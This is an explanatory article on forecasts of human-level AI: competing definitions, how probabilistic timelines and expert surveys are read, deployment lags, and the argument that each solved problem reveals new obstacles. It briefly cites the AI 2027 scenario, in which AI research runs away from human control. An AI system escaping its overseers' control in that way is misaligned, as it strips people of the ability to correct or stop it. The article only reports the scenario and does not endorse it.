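# When human-level AI might arrive, and how long research breakthroughs take to reach use

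## What is being forecast, and the steps from research result to wide use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds. Machines have long beaten people at individual games, and for decades researchers have tried to predict when a machine will match people at most intellectual work. Most writers now call that level artificial general intelligence (AGI), though they disagree about how capable a system must be to reach it. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist.

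A forecast of when AI will gain a capability doesn't tell us how long that capability will take to change anything outside the laboratory, and the delay can be long. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, a test of realistic job tasks that OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of experts. Shortly after the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Employers may have been slow to adopt a model that could do the work. Epoch AI prefers another explanation, that the model could do the test tasks but not the actual jobs. The lack of an economic effect is therefore weak evidence of slow adoption until someone has shown that the AI could do the work.

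### Definitions of human-level AI

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 and asked separate groups about two levels of AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The dates by which respondents gave each level a 50% chance of arriving were about 70 years apart, even though the two levels look almost identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

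Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". For narrower tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. If the same definition applies to HLMI, it could become feasible some time before anyone builds it.

Some surveys have set a lower threshold for HLMI. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) set out to update, defined it as a machine that can carry out human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses "HL" to mean "human-level" and defines HLMI as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the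 median person paid to do them.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and experienced forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so their dates include the time that experts need to be convinced.

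The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a different set of milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). An Automated Coder could replace all the coders at a company trying to build AGI. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could replace its researchers as well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the three, only TED-AI is human-level AI in the general sense. The group tracks the two earlier milestones because it expects automated research to speed up later progress.

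| Definition | Work covered | Human standard | Cost limit | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Feasible |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Feasible |
| HLMI, *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median paid person | None stated | Exists |
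| AGI, LEAP | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labour | On sale |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | None stated | Exists |

Suppose an AI system has no body but does 93% of the tasks in every desk occupation, from tax advice to architecture, better than nine in ten professionals, at three times their cost. It is AGI by LEAP's definition. It is not HLMI, because it costs more than people and cannot wire a house, and it falls short of FAOL for the same reasons. It is not TED-AI either, because the best tax advisers are still better than it. If its developer then improves it until it equals the best specialists at virtually every cognitive task, but its cost rises to ten times a professional's pay, it becomes TED-AI but is too expensive to still count as AGI under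 LEAP's definition. If the developer had kept the system for its own staff, it would never have met that definition.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems on a battery of cognitive abilities rather than setting a single threshold. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. The paper calls this profile "jagged" because the systems are strong in fields that depend on knowledge but weak in some basic abilities. An overall percentage therefore gives little idea of which jobs a system could do.

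As of December 2026, the leading systems are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They now write software, overhaul large programs, operate computers, work through long problems and settle open research questions. The AI company Anthropic announced its newest models on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports that in testing before release they solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. No machine does every kind of physical work, so HLMI and FAOL remain unmet. Lifland and colleagues, whose timelines are among the shortest, still place SAR and TED-AI in the future.

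### How to read a timeline

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes, so a fuller forecast gives the years by which the forecaster sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone has arrived. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap between the last two dates is more than fifty years, compared with five between the first two. Timelines tend to be lopsided in this way because an unforeseen obstacle can delay a milestone by decades, while good luck can bring it forward only as far as the present.

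Lifland has since changed his forecast. By November 2026, he and his co-authors all thought that SAR, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027. An Automated Coder by mid-2027 would not prove his older forecast wrong, because he had given it a 10% chance. Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate requires a record of many forecasts.

The 50% year is the median, which is easy to confuse with the mode, the most likely single year. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The mode and the median are both accurate summaries of this forecast, but the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%.

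Some newspaper reports confused the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI research running away from human control in 2027. A co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028 and other team members had later medians. When the group released a new model the following winter, the *Guardian* and others reported a postponement. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that these reports compared the old most likely year with a new figure based on a median, and that the new figure came from Lifland's settings rather than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had still pushed back his own median by two or three years, from 2028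 to the end of 2030.

A group forecast also requires combining individual answers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half of the respondents to the HLMI question named the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The survey's headline date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's 50% year.

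Most timelines also rest on a condition. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. LEAP's years apply only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI has arrived. In spring 2026, the median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, named 2050 as the middle date. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40% (half of 80%).

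Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If that chance is 50%, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent TED-AI from arriving by then, the overall chance is 35%. The assumption matters a lot because Lifland and colleagues are also calling for an industry-wide pause.

### From invention to diffusion

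The most useful terms for the second question, what happens after a capability exists, come from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into products that people and businesses can use. Adoption occurs when a person, team or firm decides to use such a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises. Diffusion may depend on changes to the structure of firms, social norms and the law.

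A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the steps with a legal research tool. Invention is a developer training a new version of its language model. Innovation is another company using the model to build a better research tool, and adoption is one law firm deciding to use it. Diffusion is far along only when most firms rely on the tool and have worked out who checks its output, what junior lawyers do instead and how to bill clients for work that now takes a minute. The steps don't follow a strict order, because lawyers' complaints lead the toolmaker to improve the product. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats innovation and diffusion as a loop for this reason.

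One model can also be at different stages in different trades. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same argument, uses the example of programming, where a language model is added to a code editor and individuals who adopt the editor start making simple apps for themselves. These steps don't depend on law firms adopting the model.

The company that builds a model is usually its first user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure it would not damage internal systems. On April 7, Anthropic announced access for a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only. It decided against general release because of how well the model could find and exploit software flaws.

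Internal use matters most when a company uses AI for AI research, because this can bring the next invention closer before the public has seen anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure this from outside the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described its main finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues take the comparison to be with the company's historical rate instead. They add that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

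### Choosing the dates for a lag

A deployment lag is the time from a research result to its regular use outside the laboratory, and its length depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Claude Mythos Preview took six weeks to get from Anthropic's staff to its first announced partners. Its lag to general release is undefined, because Anthropic chose not to release that model generally. Yet Mallett (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model*, reported on June 10 that the Mythos model had launched to the public, about fifteen weeks after the first internal use. The model that launched was a successor, which Anthropic describes as a new model in two configurations, Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 for trusted partners, without those safeguards. Fifteen weeks is therefore a fair figure for how long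 that class of capability took to reach the public, but not for the lag of any single model.

A product can be withdrawn after its release. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models under government directives. If a lag is measured up to the date a product became available, the measurement may therefore need a note on whether the product stayed available.

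The end date is even harder to set for wide use, because it depends on what is measured. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40% of US adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% in three years. Measured by users, generative AI spread faster, though buying a computer also cost far more than opening a chatbot. But most of those people used generative AI rarely, and it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, so measured by hours it may well have spread more slowly than the computer did. The choice of measure can move the end date by decades. Edison's first central generating station had paying customers almost at once, but electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in the productivity statistics.

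## The argument that each solved problem reveals another obstacle

People who forecast long timelines often expect problems that nobody has encountered yet. Researchers can name several things that current AI systems do badly, and a forecaster can guess how long each will take to fix. The hidden-obstacle argument is that fixing these will expose further problems, so human-level AI is further off than those guesses suggest.

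### Bengio's hills and LeCun's dates

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, gave a well-known version of the argument in 2018. Deep learning is the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, and nearly all current AI depends on it. When Martin Ford asked him in *Architects of Intelligence* what obstacles remained between deep learning and AGI, Bengio answered with a metaphor he credited to his friend Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field. In it, researchers are climbing a hill and are excited about their progress, but as they near the top they see a series of other hills beyond it. Bengio said it was impossible to tell how many more breakthroughs human-level AI would need. He refused to guess when it would arrive, except to say that it would not be in the next few years.

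Elsewhere in the interview, Ford asked about job losses, and Bengio replied that it was unclear whether the upheaval would take "a decade or three decades". He added that even if basic research stopped the next day, engineers could still draw huge benefits from what scientists already knew. He never said how long existing methods alone would need to take effect, so his range should not be read as a timeline for them. He expected social factors to slow change, and gave the example of health care, where the infrastructure takes time to change even when the technology is ready.

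Ford held his interviews between February and August 2018. The introduction to *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) explains that each interviewee could revise the text before publication, so the published remarks were considered. Ford also asked everyone for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Only two people answered on the record, Ray Kurzweil with 2029 and Rodney Brooks with 2200. The wide gap between their answers makes Bengio's refusal to name a year look reasonable.

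LeCun has been more willing to give numbers. In March 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that systems would need memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the world, all working together. He thought this would take at least a decade and probably much more, because there were many problems that researchers had not yet encountered. In December 2025 he gave five to ten years as the best case, and perhaps 20 or more if an unseen obstacle turned up. On April 1, 2026, he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, feel sure they were on a good path, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

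LeCun's earliest date therefore moved from 2034 to about the end of 2030, and then to some time after spring 2031. These are best cases without probabilities, so they are hard to score. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, he will have been wrong, but any date after 2034 fits everything he has said. He also has a financial interest, as his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative to language models. The developers he criticises, though, have far more money at stake in the opposite view.

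The argument has four premises:

1. Present methods have gaps that researchers can already name.
2. In the past, closing the visible gaps has revealed hidden ones.
3. The hidden gaps will need new concepts, not just more of what developers already do.
4. New concepts take years to find and make work.

Hardly anyone disputes that current AI has known gaps. Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, both co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which gives AI models low scores for long-term memory. It is less clear which gaps matter for a given forecast. If robots cannot wire a house, for example, HLMI has not been reached, but AGI as the LEAP panel defines it could have been.

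### Early predictions that failed

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline.

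*Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation between LeCun and Manyika, a Google executive, discusses what the pioneers of AI missed. Newell and Simon had written a program called the General Problem Solver. They reasoned that if they could state a problem as a search through possible answers, and could check whether a given answer was good, the program could solve it. They overlooked how fast the number of possible answers grows. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to choose from. With 20 cities he has about 60 quadrillion. The program's success on small puzzles did not reveal this obstacle, and the study of which problems are intractable became a field of its own.

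The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized early AI programs in the 1960s, later described what he called the first-step fallacy. People see a program solve an easy version of a problem and assume that steady improvement will lead to solving the full problem. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun similarly complains that people saw computers win at chess and concluded that machines would soon be as smart as humans.

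In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes three mistakes besides this one. People assume that what is easy for them is easy for a machine, although programmers found chess far easier to automate than clearing a table. They describe programs with words for human thought, such as "reading" and "understanding", and then take the words literally. They also assume that intelligence depends only on the brain and not on the rest of the body. Any of these mistakes can lead people to overlook an obstacle until somebody tries to build the complete system.

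Experts have badly underestimated hidden obstacles, but the famous failures are a biased sample, and AI doesn't always take longer than experts expect. Bengio told Ford that researchers had not expected the breakthroughs in speech recognition, vision, translation and Go. In 2014 he was amazed by his own group's results in getting a computer to caption images. A year earlier, he would have said it couldn't be done that soon. A chess program at MIT beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and more recently AI has advanced in mathematics far faster than many forecasts predicted.

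LeCun's appeal to seventy years of disappointment has another weakness. Solving any problem but the last leaves another obstacle, so the record would look much the same today whether one obstacle remained or fifty.

### Obstacles that fell to scale and training

LeCun thinks the remaining obstacles need new concepts because language models get their knowledge from text. In the 2024 conversation, he estimated that such a model learns from about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, so about a quadrillion bytes have reached the child's visual cortex, some fifty times as much as the model's text. LeCun infers that most human knowledge comes from watching the world and acting in it, and that text contains too little of that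 knowledge.

LeCun's interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold more useful knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun's own research gives the objection some support, because he wants to train systems that ignore unpredictable details of a scene, such as the texture of a carpet. If most of what the eye takes in is detail of this kind, a count of bytes overstates what the child has learned.

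In *Yann LeCun*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun offered a concrete test in which someone puts an object on a table and then pushes the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering the question correctly. The first ChatGPT model probably didn't learn the answer from LeCun, because its training data largely ended in September 2021, before the interview. Either some text did explain it, or the model inferred it from descriptions of similar things, but the difference hardly matters for forecasting.

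One example can refute "never", but it can't show that text is enough for every kind of physical understanding. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) describes a model that answered formal physics questions impressively but got a conversational one wrong. In that question, a toddler had noticed that the big toy truck his parent pushed off the dining table flew further than the little sedan he pushed himself. GPT-4 explained that with roughly the same push the heavier truck would have more momentum. But the distance depends on a toy's speed as it leaves the table, and the same push gives a heavier truck less speed. The paper attributes such errors to the training text and suggests that they are probably not a built-in limit of this type of network.

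Studies of colour and direction words also give more direct evidence of what models can learn from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a study in which models trained only on text represented colour words internally with a geometry that matched human colour perception. In another study, researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid written out as text, and the results suggested that its concepts similarly matched the grid's layout.

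The weaknesses the review describes are odd. GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much better, though likely answers still help them. Models have also correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one. A person who could define it would not fail that way, so it is hard to judge from human experience how serious such a failure is.

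Marcus has collected such failures for years. In January 2020 he published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. When asked to add one trophy to two, for example, it answered five. *My Bet*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a cycle in which critics name tasks that supposedly need true intelligence, a larger model does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that developers had fixed some of his examples but not the general problems, including physical, social and practical reasoning. GPT-4 came out the following year, and *GPT-4 Solves Gary Marcus-Induced Flubs* reports that it correctly answered every question listed in *My Bet*. Those questions had been online for up to three years, so some of them may have been in its training data.

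Marcus and his critics largely agree that new failures kept turning up and that they kept disappearing as models got larger. The obstacles did come one after another, but developers overcame many of them with the methods they already had.

Reasoning is harder to classify. LeCun said in 2024 that language models could not really reason and certainly could not plan. By late 2026, systems built on them were settling open research questions. LeCun replies that many of these systems are no longer pure language models. He and Manyika describe systems that produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. Developers also let models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programs and proofs. These additions weaken the hidden-obstacle argument whether or not they count as new concepts. If they do, new concepts came into use within about two years of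 GPT-4. If they don't, an obstacle that LeCun thought needed new concepts was overcome without them.

The problems have not been solved in the order he expected, either. In the 2022 conversation he advised researchers not to worry about long-term planning and reasoning until they could reproduce what a cat does. He put the basic physics of the world first on the list of problems, and the abilities that separate people from other animals at "number 634". Developers have since built systems that prove theorems, but they have not built a robot that copes with an unfamiliar room as well as a cat does.

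LeCun's argument is much stronger when applied to the physical world. By 2024 he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to train systems to predict video, and he called the results a complete failure. A language model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knew how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. Robotaxis now operate without a driver, but no system learns to drive in the roughly 20 hours a teenager needs. An obstacle this large could well delay HLMI by years.

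Bengio has changed his mind more than LeCun has. In a 2018 interview, he said that AI lacked a grasp of cause and effect, language tied to real things, and a way to learn without people labelling examples by hand. He also dismissed a runaway superintelligence as science fiction. Language models have since removed much of the need for labels, because they learn by predicting text. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he estimated that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, where he had earlier thought it would take decades or longer, and he made the dangers of AI a main subject of his work. He still thought that AI lacked deliberate reasoning, and he didn't claim that this was the last obstacle, but he no longer took it to mean that human-level AI was far off.

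### How long a new concept takes

Deep learning is good evidence that concepts take a long time to produce results. In the early 1980s, researchers discovered backpropagation, a method that adjusts a network's inner connections according to its errors. By Bengio's account, they did not succeed in training deeper networks until around 2006. LeCun told Manyika that an idea may take five to thirty years to go from a paper to changing an industry.

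For much of that time, though, researchers had the concept but lacked the equipment. LeCun recalls on the Lex Fridman Podcast that in the mid-2000s his convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, lost to hand-built methods because datasets were too small and hardware was too slow. Opinion shifted once researchers had larger datasets and graphics chips. He also describes an idea for learning from pairs of images that Geoffrey Hinton and Sue Becker proposed in the early 1990s. Nobody used it for decades, until LeCun's group revived it. A researcher with a similar idea today could test it much sooner.

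AI systems may also help to find the missing concepts. LeCun expects them to remain "diligent research assistants" for a long time, while people decide what to work on. Even on that view, a scientist with many such assistants can try more ideas, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the effect is already large. LeCun's best reply is that writing code faster doesn't give researchers the right idea. But AI has settled some open questions, which shows that it can supply ideas too, at least when someone has posed the problem precisely. Working out what is missing from AI is a vaguer task, and progress on it is harder to check.

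### The unforeseen shortcut

Discoveries nobody has foreseen can also make a problem easier. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He had good reason to think so, because most of the particles that experimenters fired at atoms missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in the newspaper and soon thought of a way around this. If the atoms of some element released two neutrons whenever one neutron struck them, each of those could strike another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going.

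Szilard spent years looking for such an element without success. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, and suggested withdrawing it. Days earlier, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found the first chemical evidence that neutrons split uranium. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses this story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn against confident claims that human-level AI is far away. The case is hand-picked, and the final years of work had the support of an enormous wartime programme. There is also a counterexample within nuclear physics. The United States set off a large fusion explosion in 1952, but nobody has yet opened a commercial fusion power station. Still, the story does expose a gap in LeCun's reasoning, because he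 allows for problems that researchers have not yet encountered but not for solutions that they may also have yet to find.

Deep learning has already produced at least one unexpected success. LeCun had spent years hoping that machines would come to understand the world by predicting video. He told Manyika how surprised he was that a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, which had not particularly interested him.

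### A toy model

Suppose that researchers tackle one problem at a time, that each takes 4 years, and that each solved problem reveals another with probability 0.8. They are certain to face the first problem, and they face a second with probability 0.8, a third with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and so on. The expected number of problems is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the expected total time is 5 × 4 = 20 years.

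Now suppose that each problem takes half as long as the one before, perhaps because AI does more and more of the research. The expected number of problems is still five. The expected time is 4 + (0.8 × 2) + (0.64 × 1) + … years. Each term is 0.4 times the one before, so the total is 4/(1 − 0.4), or about 6.7 years. In general, if *p* is the chance of another problem and each problem takes *r* times as long as the last, the expected total is 4/(1 − *pr*) years, if *pr* is less than 1.

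| Chance that a solved problem reveals another | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes equally long | Each takes 10% longer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.7 years | 10 years | 11.8 years |
| 0.8 | 6.7 years | 20 years | 33.3 years |
| 0.9 | 7.3 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1 | 8 years | No end | No end |

The estimated wait depends mostly on how the time per problem is assumed to change. If the times keep halving, the total cannot exceed 8 years even if the problems never end, so the number of problems hardly matters. If the times stay the same, raising the chance of another problem from 0.6 to 0.9 quadruples the wait. LeCun and Bengio concentrated on the number of obstacles, but a forecaster needs to know at least as much about the pace of research.

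The expected total of 6.7 years rests on the strong assumption that research speed doubles after every problem. If AI doubled the speed once and then gave no further help, each problem would take 2 years and the expected total would be 10. At some point, training runs, new data centres and experiments with robots will limit how quickly a problem can be solved. If no problem can take less than a year, the expected total rises from 6.7 to 8.8 years.

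The assumption that the probability stays at 0.8 is also open to doubt. People have a limited range of abilities, so the chance of another obstacle ought to fall as machines match more of them. If the probability is constant, as in a literal reading of the hill metaphor, the expected wait returns to 20 years whenever a new problem appears, however many problems researchers have already solved.

The model also leaves out discoveries like fission. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance of a shortcut that removes all the remaining problems at once. If each problem takes 4 years to solve and has an 80% chance of revealing another, the expected wait falls from 20 years to under 11.

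Even without shortcuts, human-level AI could arrive much sooner than the average of 20 years. There is a 20% chance that the first problem is the last, in which case human-level AI would be 4 years away. The median wait is 16 years, and there is an 11% chance of waiting more than 40.

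## Surveys of AI researchers

Nobody knows how many obstacles remain before human-level AI, so people have often asked AI researchers when they expect it to arrive. These researchers know the technology better than almost anyone, but most have no particular practice at forecasting, and their answers vary a lot with the wording of the question.

### Surveys from 2012 to 2022

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the field's hundred most-cited authors. Of the 549 people asked, 170 (31%) replied. The survey defined HLMI as a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. In each group, the median year by which respondents gave HLMI an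 even chance of arriving fell between 2040 and 2050. Respondents expected AI far beyond human ability within another 30 years. Nearly two-thirds of the people from the AGI conferences replied, but only a tenth of the Greek association did, so people already drawn to the subject made up much of the sample.

Martin Ford's 2018 interviews produced much later dates. Eighteen of his 23 interviewees gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, all anonymously except Kurzweil and Brooks, and the average answer was 2099. The sample was small but included several of the best-known scientists in the field.

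The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, held in 2016, which surveyed 352 authors from two leading conferences, 21% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2136. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with 738 authors, a response rate of 17%. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gave the new HLMI date as 2059, which the team later corrected to 2060. The FAOL date moved later, to 2164. Between the two surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from about 45 years to about 38.

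A separate survey in 2019 went to 2,652 researchers, of whom 524 took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports forecasts from 296 of them, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the combined date moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

### The 2023 survey

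In October 2023, Grace and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone they could reach who had published in the past year at five leading conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) did.

Grace and colleagues report a combined forecast that gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Full automation of labor (FAOL) had a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey for HLMI and forty-eight years earlier for FAOL. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the shift, because those from the two original conferences gave similar answers to the rest. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys.

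| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013, Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 | – |
| 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* | 524, of whom 296 gave these forecasts | 20% | 2060 | – |
| 2022, Grace and colleagues | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

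The 2012–2013 and 2019 surveys set a lower bar for HLMI than the other three, so only the AI Impacts dates are directly comparable.

The journal version of the 2023 survey results appeared in October 2025, two years after the researchers answered. They had seen GPT-4 but none of the later models that work through a problem at length, so the 2047 estimate reflects what they knew in 2023.

The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts have already proved far too cautious. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal within 22 years, or by around 2045, but AI was settling open mathematical questions within three years. The equivalent forecast for installing the wiring in a new house was 17 years, and no machine has yet done that. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' dates for individual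 tasks also moved much less than their dates for HLMI. The average date for the 32 tasks in both surveys came forward by only one year.

The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. This is the closest the survey comes to forecasting how long human-level AI would take to change the world. The 2016 respondents gave the same two figures, so although a year of ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' minds about when HLMI would arrive, it doesn't seem to have changed how quickly they expect its effects to follow.

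### How three answers become a curve

The survey team fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. This is a standard formula for waiting times, with no probability before the starting date and a long tail afterwards. Its density at *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* sets how far it stretches over time.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw answers from 2023. Among people who were asked for years, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Take a respondent who gave exactly these three answers. A gamma curve with *k* of about 1.5 and *θ* of about 17 years fits them well:

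| Years after the survey | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | – | 24% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | – | 81% |
| 50 | 90% | 88% |

The curve misses the last answer slightly because two adjustable numbers usually can't match three points. Some misses are much larger, as when one respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points and found that the combined forecast hardly changed.

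The next step is to average the respondents' probabilities for each year. If the respondent above gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, a more optimistic colleague gives 95%, and a sceptic gives 2%, the average is 49%.

Averaging affects the result more than curve-fitting does, especially for FAOL. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents had curves close to 0% and another had curves close to 100%. If 45 of 100 people were certain that FAOL would arrive by 2080, and the other 55 were certain that it would not arrive before 2200, the average would stay at 45% for 120 years. If six of the 55 changed their minds and agreed with the 45, the average would reach 51% by 2080, and the headline date would be at least 120 years earlier. Real answers are less extreme, but this effect may partly explain why the FAOL date moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023. In Adamczewski's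 calculation, the average FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 but 80% only in 2843.

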